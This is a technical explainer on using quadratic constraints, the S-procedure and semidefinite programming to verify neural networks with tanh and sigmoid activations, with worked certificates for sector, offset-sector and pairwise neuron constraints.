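# Quadratic and integral quadratic constraints for verifying neural networks with tanh and sigmoid activations

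## What is a quadratic constraint, and how does it prove something about a network?

A quadratic constraint is an inequality of degree two that every input-output pair of a function satisfies. For example, the value of the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between zero and its input, so y = tanh(x) satisfies y(x − y) ≥ 0 for every real number x. Control engineers have used such inequalities since the 1940s, at first to prove that a control system with one nonlinear part stays stable. Since 2019 researchers have also used them to prove properties of neural networks. The verifier (the program that looks for the proof) replaces the exact function with a list of inequalities that the function satisfies, and uses only that list in the proof. This method suits tanh and the logistic sigmoid, the two classic S-shaped activation functions, because both satisfy many simple inequalities, while exact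 reasoning about them involves exponentials. Integral quadratic constraints extend the idea to signals that change over time.

### The network and the question

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a fixed scalar function, the activation function, to every entry of the result. The number that enters a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation. With L hidden layers, and with φ standing for the activation function applied entry by entry, the network computes

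x⁰ = x,  xᵏ⁺¹ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ) for k = 0, …, L − 1,  f(x) = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ.

The logistic sigmoid is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with values between 0 and 1. Tanh is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), with values between −1 and 1. Since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, the two have the same shape. Both increase everywhere and flatten out at the two ends.

Proving a network correct requires a formal statement of what it should do. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that it is incredibly hard to state formally which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Other properties can be stated formally, such as robustness, which means that small changes to an image should not change its label. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, express the general question as an inclusion between sets. Let X be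 the set of inputs that might occur and S the set of acceptable outputs. The network f is safe if f(X) ⊆ S, meaning that every input in X gives an output in S. For an image classifier, X could contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and S every list of scores in which the photograph's class has the highest score.

### Why the exact question is hard

Much of the early work on verification dealt with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x). Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so a program can in principle go through every combination of pieces across the neurons. Verifying a ReLU network is still NP-complete, so no method solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

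With tanh and the sigmoid even the "in principle" is in doubt. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, considered networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and one logarithmic activation. They proved that an algorithm which settles every verification question about these networks exists if and only if an algorithm exists for deciding every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski posed that second problem in the 1950s. The known positive answer depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials and algebraic independence, and Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, still assume the conjecture to derive it. (The equivalence concerns the four activations together. It leaves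 room for networks with tanh alone to be easier.)

The usual solution is to relax the question by allowing a tolerance δ. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies this version as a search for an allowed input whose output reaches a target set, such as the unsafe outputs. The verifier must answer yes if some allowed input produces an output within δ of the target, and no if every allowed input produces an output more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. This version is decidable, but Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for tanh and sigmoid networks even when no layer has more than six neurons.

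### Relaxation

A relaxation replaces the exact graph of a function with a larger set that contains it and is easier to reason about. For tanh, the graph is a curve in the plane, and the larger set is a region containing that curve. Each neuron in the relaxed network can return any output y for which the pair (pre-activation, y) lies in the region. One input can therefore lead to many outputs, but the real network's output is always among them. So the set of outputs that the relaxed network can produce from X contains f(X), and if that set lies inside S, then f(X) does too.

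If the larger set extends outside S, it doesn't follow that the real network's outputs do too. The offending output may be a false alarm that only the relaxed network can produce. Isac and colleagues call a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always terminates. A verifier that uses relaxation is sound only if it treats a failed proof as "don't know", which leaves some questions unanswered. The gap between what such a method can prove and what is true is called conservatism, and its size depends on how tightly the region fits the curve.

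### Quadratic constraints and the constant 1

Fazlyab and colleagues describe the region by quadratic inequalities. Their definition runs as follows. A function φ satisfies the quadratic constraint given by a symmetric matrix Q if

(x, φ(x), 1)ᵀ Q (x, φ(x), 1) ≥ 0 for all x,

where (x, φ(x), 1) is the column vector that stacks the input, the output and the number one. The inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0 has this form, with the matrix

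```
 0    1/2   0
1/2   -1    0
 0     0    0
```

Multiplying out recovers xy − y². Q is useful only if it has both positive and negative eigenvalues. If it has no negative eigenvalue, the inequality holds for every pair (x, y) and so gives no information about φ.

If Q₁ and Q₂ both hold for φ, so does any sum of the two with nonnegative weights. A short list of inequalities therefore generates a cone of valid constraints from which a solver can choose. Each inequality added to the list can shrink the region around the curve, but it also adds an unknown to the computation. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat the choice of list as a balance between tightness and the amount of computation.

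The 1 at the end of the vector adds linear terms (x·1 and y·1) and a constant (1·1) to the quadratic expression, which are needed to bound the activation's output. Without them, the expression contains only x², xy and y², so if a point (x, y) satisfies the inequality, every multiple of it, such as (10x, 10y), does too. An inequality of this kind cannot express the fact that tanh never exceeds 1. With the extra terms, the bounds on the sigmoid's output can be written as y(1 − y) ≥ 0, and those on tanh as (1 − y)(1 + y) ≥ 0.

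Biases need the 1 as well. In a network with one hidden layer, the constraint on the activation functions concerns the pre-activation v = W⁰x + b⁰ and the hidden output z = φ(v), whereas the input set concerns x. The verifier has to bring both into the same variables. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas write out the step in a companion paper, *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019): the vector (v, z, 1) equals the matrix

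```
W⁰   0   b⁰
0    I   0
0    0   1
```

times the vector (x, z, 1). Substituting this into the constraint turns a quadratic inequality in (v, z, 1) into one in (x, z, 1), and the bias sits in the column that multiplies the 1. Deeper networks need a longer vector, with the outputs of all the layers in it, and the same substitution.

### From inequalities to a proof

The known facts and the property to be proved are now all quadratic inequalities. The known inequalities are F₁ ≥ 0, …, Fₚ ≥ 0, where some describe the input set and others describe the activation functions. The verifier must determine whether they imply the target inequality, F₀ ≥ 0.

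The S-procedure is a way of showing that it does. Look for nonnegative numbers τ₁, …, τₚ such that

F₀ − τ₁F₁ − … − τₚFₚ ≥ 0 at every point, with no conditions attached.

If such numbers τ, called multipliers, exist, then F₀ is a sum of known quantities with nonnegative weights plus a remainder that is never negative. Wherever all the known inequalities hold, every term is nonnegative, so F₀ is too.

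The remainder can be checked with linear algebra. A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its symmetric matrix (the one that goes with the vector ending in 1) has no negative eigenvalues. Each entry of that matrix is a linear function of the unknown multipliers plus a constant, so the eigenvalue condition is called a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. Minimising a linear function of the unknowns subject to an LMI is a semidefinite program, or SDP. When all the matrices are diagonal, the LMI reduces to ordinary linear inequalities and the SDP becomes a linear program, so semidefinite programming generalises linear programming. The SDP replaces the hard search over inputs with a search over multipliers. This new problem is convex, and *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) explains that algorithms solve it to any prescribed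 accuracy in polynomial time.

The S-procedure can fail to prove a bound that follows from the known inequalities, however well those inequalities fit the activation function. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) gives a small example. The inequalities u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 imply uv ≥ 1, but no choice of multipliers proves it. A proof would subtract nonnegative multiples of the known inequalities, including a(u² − 1) and b(v² − 1), from uv − 1 and leave a remainder that is nonnegative for all u and v. The remainder contains −au² and −bv², which make it negative for large u or v unless a = b = 0. Then uv is the only quadratic term, and it is negative whenever u and v have opposite signs. The linear terms from u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 are too small to offset it far from the origin. With a single known inequality, the S-procedure can prove every quadratic inequality that follows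 from it, provided that some point satisfies the known inequality strictly. A network supplies many inequalities, so the S-procedure is in general a second source of conservatism, in addition to the relaxation.

### A certificate for one neuron

Take one neuron, y = tanh(x), with x between −1 and 1. Suppose the verifier knows two things:

- y(x − y) ≥ 0, from the shape of tanh;
- 1 − x² ≥ 0, from the input set.

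It wants the smallest number c for which it can prove y ≤ c. Give the first inequality the multiplier λ and the second the multiplier τ. The remainder is c − y − λy(x − y) − τ(1 − x²), and its matrix, for the vector (x, y, 1), is

```
  τ     -λ/2     0
-λ/2     λ     -1/2
  0     -1/2    c-τ
```

The semidefinite program is to minimise c while λ and τ stay nonnegative and this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The answer is c = 1, with λ = 1 and τ = 1/2. For those values the eigenvalues are 0, 1/2 and 3/2, and the remainder is a sum of two squares:

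1 − y = y(x − y) + ½(1 − x²) + ½(x − y)² + ½(1 − y)².

Anyone can check this equation by multiplying out the right-hand side, without trusting the solver that found the weights. The first two terms on the right are nonnegative for this neuron, and the two squares are nonnegative for any numbers, so y ≤ 1.

The true maximum is tanh(1) ≈ 0.762, so the certified bound of 1 is too high by 0.238. At x = 1, the terms of the identity add up to this gap, with y(x − y) contributing 0.182 and each of the two squares 0.028. Better multipliers would not lower the bound, because the point x = 1, y = 1 satisfies both of the known inequalities, with equality, although it is not on the graph of tanh. Any bound proved from these two inequalities alone must also hold at that point, so it cannot be below 1. The eigenvalue 0 reflects this, since its eigenvector (1, 1, 1) is the same point with the constant appended.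 All of the conservatism here comes from the relaxation, and the S-procedure adds none.

The same example shows how a proof can fail. The statement y ≤ 0.9 is true for this neuron, but the verifier cannot prove it with its current inequalities because the point (1, 1) satisfies them all. Proving a tighter bound requires another inequality that tanh satisfies and (1, 1) violates, and many such inequalities exist.

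Quadratic constraints are a roundabout way to bound tanh for a single neuron. The function is increasing, so evaluating it at x = 1 gives the exact maximum. The constraints become useful when many neurons feed into one another, because one semidefinite program can combine the constraints on all of them, while a method that bounds each neuron separately ignores how their outputs vary together.

### History

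According to Boyd and colleagues, the method grew out of Lyapunov's stability theory of about 1890, which Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union applied in the 1940s to control systems with a nonlinearity in the actuator. They solved the resulting inequalities by hand, which limited them to very small systems. Pólik and Terlaky credit Lur'e and Postnikov with probably the first practical use of the S-procedure, and Yakubovich with proving in 1971 that it is exact for one constraint. Large problems required numerical solvers, and in 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods that apply directly to linear matrix inequalities. Quadratic constraints became a standard tool of robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain and nonlinear components. In 2019 Fazlyab and colleagues applied them to neural networks by treating the activation functions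 as the nonlinear component. Earlier work had applied semidefinite programming to networks, with one relaxation for single-layer sigmoid networks and another for deep piecewise-linear ones. The 2019 framework covers deep networks with general activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid.

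## Which quadratic inequalities does a single tanh or sigmoid neuron satisfy?

The standard quadratic inequalities for a tanh neuron come from two facts. The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), is positive and at most 1, which gives the sector bound and the slope restriction. The values of tanh lie strictly between −1 and 1, which gives the value bound. These inequalities hold for every real input. If the verifier also has an interval that contains the neuron's pre-activation, it can replace the slope bounds 0 and 1 with tighter bounds.

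### Sector bound and value bound

The line from the origin to a point (x, tanh(x)) on the curve has slope tanh(x)/x. By the mean value theorem, this slope equals the derivative of tanh somewhere between the two points, so it lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y = tanh(x) always lies between 0 and x, which gives the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0, called the sector bound.

The region it leaves consists of two wedges that meet at the origin. The right-hand wedge lies between the horizontal axis and the line y = x, and the left-hand one is the same wedge turned through 180 degrees. More generally, a function lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph stays between the lines through the origin with slopes α and β, which as an inequality is

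(y − αx)(βx − y) ≥ 0.

Tanh lies in the sector [0, 1], meaning that its graph stays between the lines y = 0 and y = x. This bound is tight near zero but loosens farther out, because the gap between the lines keeps growing while tanh levels off.

The value bound, 1 − y² ≥ 0, leaves the horizontal strip between y = −1 and y = 1. Suppose x can be anything in [−3, 3]. The sector alone allows y = 3, the value bound cuts this to 1, and the true maximum is tanh(3) ≈ 0.995. Over the same interval, the area of the region falls from 9 to 5. The proof of y ≤ 1 needs no information about x at all, since

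1 − y = ½(1 − y²) + ½(1 − y)².

For x in [−1, 1], the strip excludes no additional points, because the sector already keeps y between −1 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues give the general form for any function whose outputs lie between constants p and q. For one neuron, it is (y − p)(q − y) ≥ 0.

### Slope restriction around a fixed point

The mean value theorem applies to any two points of the curve, so every chord of tanh has a slope between 0 and 1. Fix one end of the chord at x\*, with y\* = tanh(x\*), and let the other end be (x, y). The slope restriction then reads

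(y − y\*)((x − x\*) − (y − y\*)) ≥ 0.

This is the sector bound with the tip of the wedges moved from the origin to (x\*, y\*), and control engineers call it an offset sector. Like the value bound, it needs the 1 at the end of the vector (x, y, 1). (If the second point is the input and output of another neuron, the same inequality links the two neurons.)

An offset sector excludes some points that the sector through the origin allows. One is (1, 1), which blocked the earlier attempt to prove y ≤ 0.9 for x in [−1, 1] but violates the offset sector for every positive x\*. With x\* = 1, the offset sector gives the exact maximum of y on this interval, because the upper edge of the wedge to the left of x\* is the horizontal line y = y\*, so y ≤ tanh(1) ≈ 0.762 whenever x ≤ 1.

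The S-procedure cannot make full use of this. Write t for tanh(1). The best bound it can prove from the two sectors and the input set is 2t − t² ≈ 0.943, and the certificate is

2t − t² − y = (2t − 1)·y(x − y) + (y − t)((x − 1) − (y − t)) + (t/2)(1 − x²) + 2t(y − x/2 − ½)².

The new inequality lowers the bound from 1, but the bound is still 0.181 too high, even though no point above 0.762 satisfies all the inequalities. Adding the output bound t² − y² ≥ 0 as a separate constraint fixes this. With multiplier 1/(2t), it proves y ≤ t. Redundant inequalities can therefore be worth including in a semidefinite program, because the solver works with weighted sums of the inequalities rather than the region they describe.

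### Closer slopes on a known interval

The ratio tanh(x)/x falls steadily from 1 at x = 0 towards 0 as x moves away from zero in either direction. If x is known to lie in an interval [l, u], the smallest and largest values of the ratio on that interval give a narrower sector, called a local sector.

| Interval | Lower slope α | Upper slope β | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| entirely positive | tanh(u)/u | tanh(l)/l | [1, 3]: 0.332 and 0.762 |
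| entirely negative | tanh(l)/l | tanh(u)/u | [−3, −1]: 0.332 and 0.762 |
| contains zero | the smaller of the two ratios | 1 | [−1, 3]: 0.332 and 1 |

When the interval contains zero, the upper slope has to be 1, because the line y = x is tangent to the curve at the origin. The endpoint farther from zero determines the lower slope. For intervals on one side of zero, Fazlyab and colleagues give a single formula, but it is written for positive intervals and returns α and β in the wrong order on negative ones. This doesn't affect the quadratic inequality, because swapping α and β leaves the product unchanged, but it would matter in a program that uses α as a lower slope.

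Some papers use looser bounds when the interval contains zero. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) draws the three cases separately and uses slope 1 on both sides of zero in the third. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar third case, −|x| ≤ tanh(x) ≤ |x|, which does not even require tanh(x) to have the same sign as x. For the interval [−1, 3] and an input of 2, this bound allows every output from −2 to 2, while the local sector allows only those from 0.663 to 2.

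Even a local sector can be loose, because both of its lines must pass through the origin. On [1, 3], the upper line touches the curve at x = 1 but reaches 2.285 at x = 3. An offset local sector is tighter because its lines cross at a point on the curve within the interval, such as x\* = 2, where tanh is 0.964. The chords from that point to the curve at x = 1 and x = 3 have slopes 0.202 and 0.031. Since tanh is concave for positive inputs, the chords from x\* to all other points in the interval have slopes between these two. The offset local sector with these slopes covers an area of 0.17 over [1, 3], about a tenth of the 1.72 covered by the local sector through the origin.

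Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use offset sectors because the pre-activations in a network with biases are usually not zero when the controlled system is at rest. They place the tip of each neuron's sector at its resting value. The lower slope is the smaller of the two chord slopes, and the upper slope is 1, which they note can be tightened. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications*, use the same form because they find the global sector too conservative for judging stability. Each neuron has its own pair of slopes and nonnegative multiplier, and summing the weighted inequalities over all neurons gives one quadratic inequality for the whole network.

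The slopes 0.332 and 0.762 are valid only for x between 1 and 3, but the inequality built from them does not include that restriction. The solver can use the interval only if (x − 1)(3 − x) ≥ 0 is added as a further constraint.

### Where the intervals come from

The bounds usually come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time. The verifier starts with an interval for each network input. A pre-activation is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a bias, and Yin and colleagues give its range in closed form. If the interval for the j-th input has midpoint cⱼ and half-width rⱼ, the weights are wⱼ, and the bias is b, then the pre-activation lies within Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ of Σwⱼcⱼ + b. Tanh is increasing, so the neuron's output lies between the values of tanh at the two ends of this range. These output intervals become the input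 intervals for the next layer, and the calculation repeats.

If two tanh neurons in the first layer have pre-activations in [1, 3] and [−1, 1], their outputs z₁ and z₂ lie in [0.762, 0.995] and [−0.762, 0.762]. For a tanh neuron in the second layer with pre-activation 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5, IBP gives the bounds 1.262 and 3.252, and the local sector has slopes 0.307 and 0.675.

IBP takes little more computation than evaluating the network, but it assumes that the quantities in each sum can reach their extreme values independently. In the example, if z₁ can be large only when z₂ is also large, the true range is narrower than the computed interval. The excess width tends to accumulate with depth, and wide intervals bring the slopes back towards 0 and 1. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) mentions CROWN, a method based on linear bounds,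 which can give better intervals but takes longer. When the network is part of a feedback loop, its inputs depend on its own earlier outputs, so the proof must also show that the pre-activations stay inside the assumed intervals. IBP with local sectors is still used, for example in *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026), which applies it to a tanh controller for processes in which something spreads and reacts at the same time.

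### Several sectors at once

A verifier can impose any number of valid sectors on the same neuron, and the output must then lie in all of them. Fazlyab and colleagues propose this for activation functions other than ReLU, and illustrate it with the tanh curve inside the intersection of three sectors. The following table gives the outputs that each inequality allows at x = 2 for a tanh neuron with its pre-activation in [1, 3]. The true output is 0.964.

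| Constraint | Outputs allowed at x = 2 |
|---|---|
| sector through the origin, slopes 0 and 1 | 0 to 2 |
| value bound | −1 to 1 |
| sector through the origin, slopes 0.332 and 0.762 | 0.663 to 1.523 |
| offset sector at x\* = 1, slopes 0 and 1 | 0.762 to 1.762 |
| offset sector at x\* = 3, slopes 0 and 1 | −0.005 to 0.995 |
| all five together | 0.762 to 0.995 |

The two offset sectors alone produce the last row. Between two neighbouring tips (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), offset sectors with slopes 0 and 1 restrict (x, y) to a parallelogram with two horizontal sides, at heights y₁ and y₂, and two sides of slope 1. The vertical gap is therefore at most y₂ − y₁, and adding enough tips makes it as small as desired. Nineteen tips, at the points where tanh equals −0.9, −0.8, …, 0.9, keep the gap to 0.1 or less everywhere if the value bound covers the two tails.

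Nineteen extra multipliers per neuron add a lot of computation to a semidefinite program, so in practice the number of sectors is small. Newton and Papachristodoulou use two for the sigmoid and two for tanh. They call the single sector for the sigmoid very conservative, and explain that two well-placed ones capture the inflection point, where the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. However, the second sector doubles the number of inequalities and makes the optimisation more computationally demanding. In a second paper, *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022), they start from one local sector for tanh, with slopes α and 1, where α comes from IBP. They add that two overlapping sectors can be better when the IBP intervals are wide. This makes sense because the curve is nearly straight on a short interval, so one well-placed sector follows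 it closely, while a long interval that contains zero includes both bends. Khalife and colleagues instead fit quadratic inequalities numerically to the relevant piece of the curve.

### The logistic sigmoid

Solved for σ, the identity tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1 shows how to shift and rescale tanh to get the logistic sigmoid:

σ(x) = (1 + tanh(x/2))/2.

Every inequality for tanh becomes one for the sigmoid if x/2 takes the place of the input and 2y − 1 takes the place of the output. The substitution is linear apart from a constant, so quadratic inequalities stay quadratic and lose nothing. The sector bound becomes, after division by 4,

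(y − ½)(½ + x/4 − y) ≥ 0,

which is the single sector that Newton and Papachristodoulou call very conservative.

The sigmoid's sector has its tip at (0, ½). No sector through the origin can contain the sigmoid, because such a sector allows only y = 0 at x = 0, and σ(0) = ½. The sigmoid is symmetric about (0, ½), since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so σ(x) − ½ is odd although σ itself is not. Ma and colleagues assume an activation function that is zero at zero and list the sigmoid as a possible choice, which is correct only after subtracting ½.

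The slope of the sigmoid is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is at most ¼. Fazlyab and colleagues give its slope range as [0, 1], which is valid but four times too wide. At x = 1, a sector with its tip at (0, ½) and slopes 0 and 1 allows outputs up to 1.5, so it gives a weaker upper limit than the bound σ(x) ≤ 1. An upper slope of ¼ reduces the sector's limit to 0.75, and the true output is 0.731. Newton and Papachristodoulou use [0, ¼].

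Local slopes convert in the same way. A sigmoid neuron with its pre-activation in [2, 6] corresponds to a tanh neuron on [1, 3]. The sigmoid's slopes, measured from (0, ½), range from 0.083 to 0.190, a quarter of the tanh values. You can also convert a whole sigmoid network into a tanh network that computes the same function by halving the weights and biases that feed the sigmoids, halving the weights that leave them, and adjusting the next layer's biases.

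### Why ReLU has an exact description and tanh does not

For ReLU, three one-neuron conditions leave no gap at all. Fazlyab and colleagues state the equivalence: y = max(0, x) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x  and  y² = xy.

The equation y(y − x) = 0 means that the point (x, y) lies on the line y = 0 or the line y = x. The inequality y ≥ x removes the half of the first line where x is positive, and y ≥ 0 removes the half of the second where x is negative, leaving the graph of ReLU. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) calls y ≥ 0 positivity, y ≥ x positive complement, and the equation complementarity. The equation is especially useful in the S-procedure because its multiplier may have either sign.

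No finite list of quadratic conditions describes the tanh curve exactly. Suppose one did. We can write each equation as two inequalities of the form q(x, y) ≥ 0 and drop any in which q is identically zero. At each point of the curve, at least one inequality must hold with equality. Otherwise every q would be positive there and, by continuity, on a small disc around the point, which includes points off the curve. The curve has infinitely many points with x between 0 and 1 and the list is finite, so one q must be zero at infinitely many of them. Tanh is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, so q(x, tanh(x)) is analytic too. An analytic function with infinitely many zeros on a bounded closed interval is zero everywhere, so q(x, tanh(x)) = 0 for every x. Since tanh(x) approaches 1 and −1 exponentially fast as x goes to ∞ and −∞, the coefficients of x², xy and x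 in q must all be zero. That leaves a nonzero polynomial in y alone, which has at most two roots, but tanh takes infinitely many values.

This argument doesn't apply to ReLU because its graph consists of two straight pieces, and the equation y(y − x) = 0 describes both of their lines. For tanh, offset sectors at every point x\* would together describe the curve exactly, but that takes infinitely many inequalities. Describing each ReLU neuron exactly doesn't guarantee an exact proof for the whole network, since the S-procedure can be conservative when it combines the neurons. For ReLU networks, Khalife and colleagues keep the scalar description and look for improvements in constraints that couple neurons and in tighter bounds on each neuron.

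A designer who is free to choose the activation function can avoid the problem. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose the function cx/√(1 + (cx)²), which is odd, increasing and bounded by −1 and 1, as tanh is. Its graph satisfies

y²(1 + (cx)²) = (cx)²  and  xy ≥ 0,

and no other points do. The equation has degree four, so it calls for sum-of-squares programming, a form of semidefinite programming for polynomials of higher degree. For c = 1.171, the value in their plot, the function stays within 0.045 of tanh for every input.

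The same formula applies to an existing tanh network if a bounded error term is added, and Detailleur and colleagues point out that this needs no intervals from IBP. However, the sector bound forces y = 0 at x = 0, while the approximation allows an error of up to about 0.045 in either direction. This matters little when bounding a network's outputs, but it makes it harder to prove that a controlled system settles exactly at its equilibrium.

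## What do oddness and the repetition of one function across neurons add?

The inequalities so far treat each neuron separately, as if each had a different activation function. In most networks, all the neurons share one function, which control engineers call a repeated nonlinearity. Tanh is also odd, meaning that tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Each of these facts gives an inequality that links two neurons, which lets a verifier prove bounds that it cannot prove from the one-neuron sector and value bounds alone.

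### Two neurons with the same function

Take two tanh neurons with pre-activations xᵢ and xⱼ and outputs yᵢ and yⱼ. Both points lie on the same curve, so the chord between them has a slope between 0 and 1, and yᵢ − yⱼ lies between 0 and xᵢ − xⱼ. As a quadratic inequality, this is

(yᵢ − yⱼ)((xᵢ − xⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

The constraint on a pair of neurons is the offset sector with the second neuron's input and output in place of the fixed point (x\*, y\*). The two neurons can be in different layers as long as they have the same activation function. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore apply the constraint across the whole network, and they expect the largest gains in deep networks.

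As an example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a small network compute

d = tanh(x + 0.1) − tanh(x).

The true range of d is 0.039 to just under 0.1. IBP bounds the two terms separately and gives −1.478 to 1.562. The sector and value bounds are tighter because both neurons depend on the same x, but they still allow d = 1, for example when x = 1, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Local sectors reduce the largest allowed value of d to about 0.345.

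In the pairwise constraint, the difference between the pre-activations is 0.1 for every x. The constraint becomes d(0.1 − d) ≥ 0, which holds only when d is between 0 and 0.1. The S-procedure proves both ends of this range with a weight of 10:

0.1 − d = 10·d(0.1 − d) + 10(d − 0.1)²,

d = 10·d(0.1 − d) + 10d².

The upper bound is less than 0.0001 above the true maximum, which is 2 tanh(0.05). Neither certificate uses the limits on x, so the range holds for every real input.

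The constraint helps most when the two pre-activations are close together. For tanh(x + 4) − tanh(x), it gives an upper bound of 4, which is looser than the 2 given by the value bounds. If the pre-activations are equal, the constraint becomes −(yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ 0, which forces the outputs to be equal. From this constraint, the S-procedure can prove yᵢ − yⱼ ≤ ε for any ε > 0 but not for ε = 0, because the proof needs a weight of at least 1/(4ε).

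*Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Boczar, Lessard and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a linear system sends the same signal to two neurons with the same activation function, and their outputs return to it with opposite signs. The outputs cancel, so the system's state decays like 0.5ᵏ after k steps. An analysis that allows the two functions to differ, and assumes only that each is odd and has slopes between 0 and 0.3, certifies a decay of about 0.825ᵏ. When the analysis also assumes that the functions are the same, it certifies the true rate of 0.5.

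For slopes between α and β, the pairwise constraint is

(yᵢ − yⱼ − α(xᵢ − xⱼ))(β(xᵢ − xⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

A verifier can use this form when it has the pre-activation intervals. If both pre-activations lie in [1, 3], the chord of tanh between them has a slope between 0.010 and 0.420.

### The odd counterpart

Since tanh is odd, the point (−xⱼ, −yⱼ) is on the curve whenever (xⱼ, yⱼ) is. Putting it into the pairwise constraint turns the minus signs between the neurons into plus signs:

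(yᵢ + yⱼ)((xᵢ + xⱼ) − (yᵢ + yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Now let the network compute

s = tanh(x) + tanh(0.1 − x),

again with x between −1 and 1. The pre-activations always add up to 0.1, so the odd constraint is s(0.1 − s) ≥ 0, and the certificates have the same form as before:

0.1 − s = 10·s(0.1 − s) + 10(s − 0.1)²,

s = 10·s(0.1 − s) + 10s².

Even together, the sector bound, the value bound and the pairwise constraint with minus signs cannot prove an upper bound below 1 here. The function h(x) = min(1, max(0, x)) satisfies all three, so any bound proved from them must also hold when h replaces tanh. At x = 1, the sum is then h(1) + h(−0.9) = 1. The odd constraint excludes h, because oddness would require h(−1) = −h(1) = −1, but h(−1) = 0.

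The bound on s also follows from the ordinary pairwise constraint, because tanh(0.1 − x) = −tanh(x − 0.1) lets us write the sum as a difference. In any tanh network, you can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. Each flip swaps the plus-sign and minus-sign constraints for all pairs that include that neuron. In a larger network, one choice of signs may not suit every pair, but including both kinds of constraint in the verifier makes that choice unnecessary.

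The logistic sigmoid is odd only after subtracting ½ from its output, so its version contains constants:

(yᵢ + yⱼ − 1)((xᵢ + xⱼ)/4 − (yᵢ + yⱼ − 1)) ≥ 0.

### From pairs to matrices

Let x and y now be the vectors of all n pre-activations and outputs. Every sum of these constraints with nonnegative weights has the form

(x − y)ᵀ M y ≥ 0,

where the weights determine the n × n matrix M. For two neurons, the building blocks are as follows, with a semicolon separating the rows of M.

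| Constraint | M | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| sector bound for neuron 1 | [1, 0; 0, 0] | slopes between 0 and 1, and φ(0) = 0 |
| pairwise constraint | [1, −1; −1, 1] | the same function in both neurons |
| odd pairwise constraint | [1, 1; 1, 1] | the same odd function in both neurons |

Sums of matrices of the first two kinds have no positive off-diagonal entries, and each row and column adds up to at least zero. A matrix with these properties is called doubly hyperdominant. The third kind adds positive off-diagonal entries. The sums are then doubly dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the total of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and likewise for its column.

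The inequality holds for all matrices of these types, including ones that no sum of pairs can produce. Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2024), in *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems*, state the general rule. If every neuron has the same slope-restricted function with φ(0) = 0, then M can be any doubly hyperdominant matrix. If the function is also odd, M can be any doubly dominant matrix. Pairs and sectors give only symmetric matrices, but the rule also covers matrices such as

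```
 1  -1   0
 0   1  -1
-1   0   1
```

With uᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ, this matrix gives the inequality

u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ + u₃y₃ ≥ u₁y₂ + u₂y₃ + u₃y₁.

It follows from the rearrangement inequality of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, by which the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists of numbers is largest when both lists are in the same order. Here they are, because tanh(x) and x − tanh(x) both increase with x, so shuffling the outputs cannot raise the total.

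The same fact proves the rule for doubly hyperdominant matrices. Suppose first that every row and column of M sums to zero, and choose a positive number r at least as large as every diagonal entry. Then S = I − M/r has nonnegative entries, and its rows and columns each sum to 1. By Birkhoff's theorem, S is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which shuffle a vector's entries. M is then r times a weighted average of matrices I − P, where P is a permutation matrix, and each I − P gives a rearrangement inequality. If some rows or columns of M have positive sums, we can make all the sums zero by adding a row and column for an imaginary neuron with input 0 and output 0. For odd functions, the argument works with absolute values, since |y| and |x − y| both increase with |x|.

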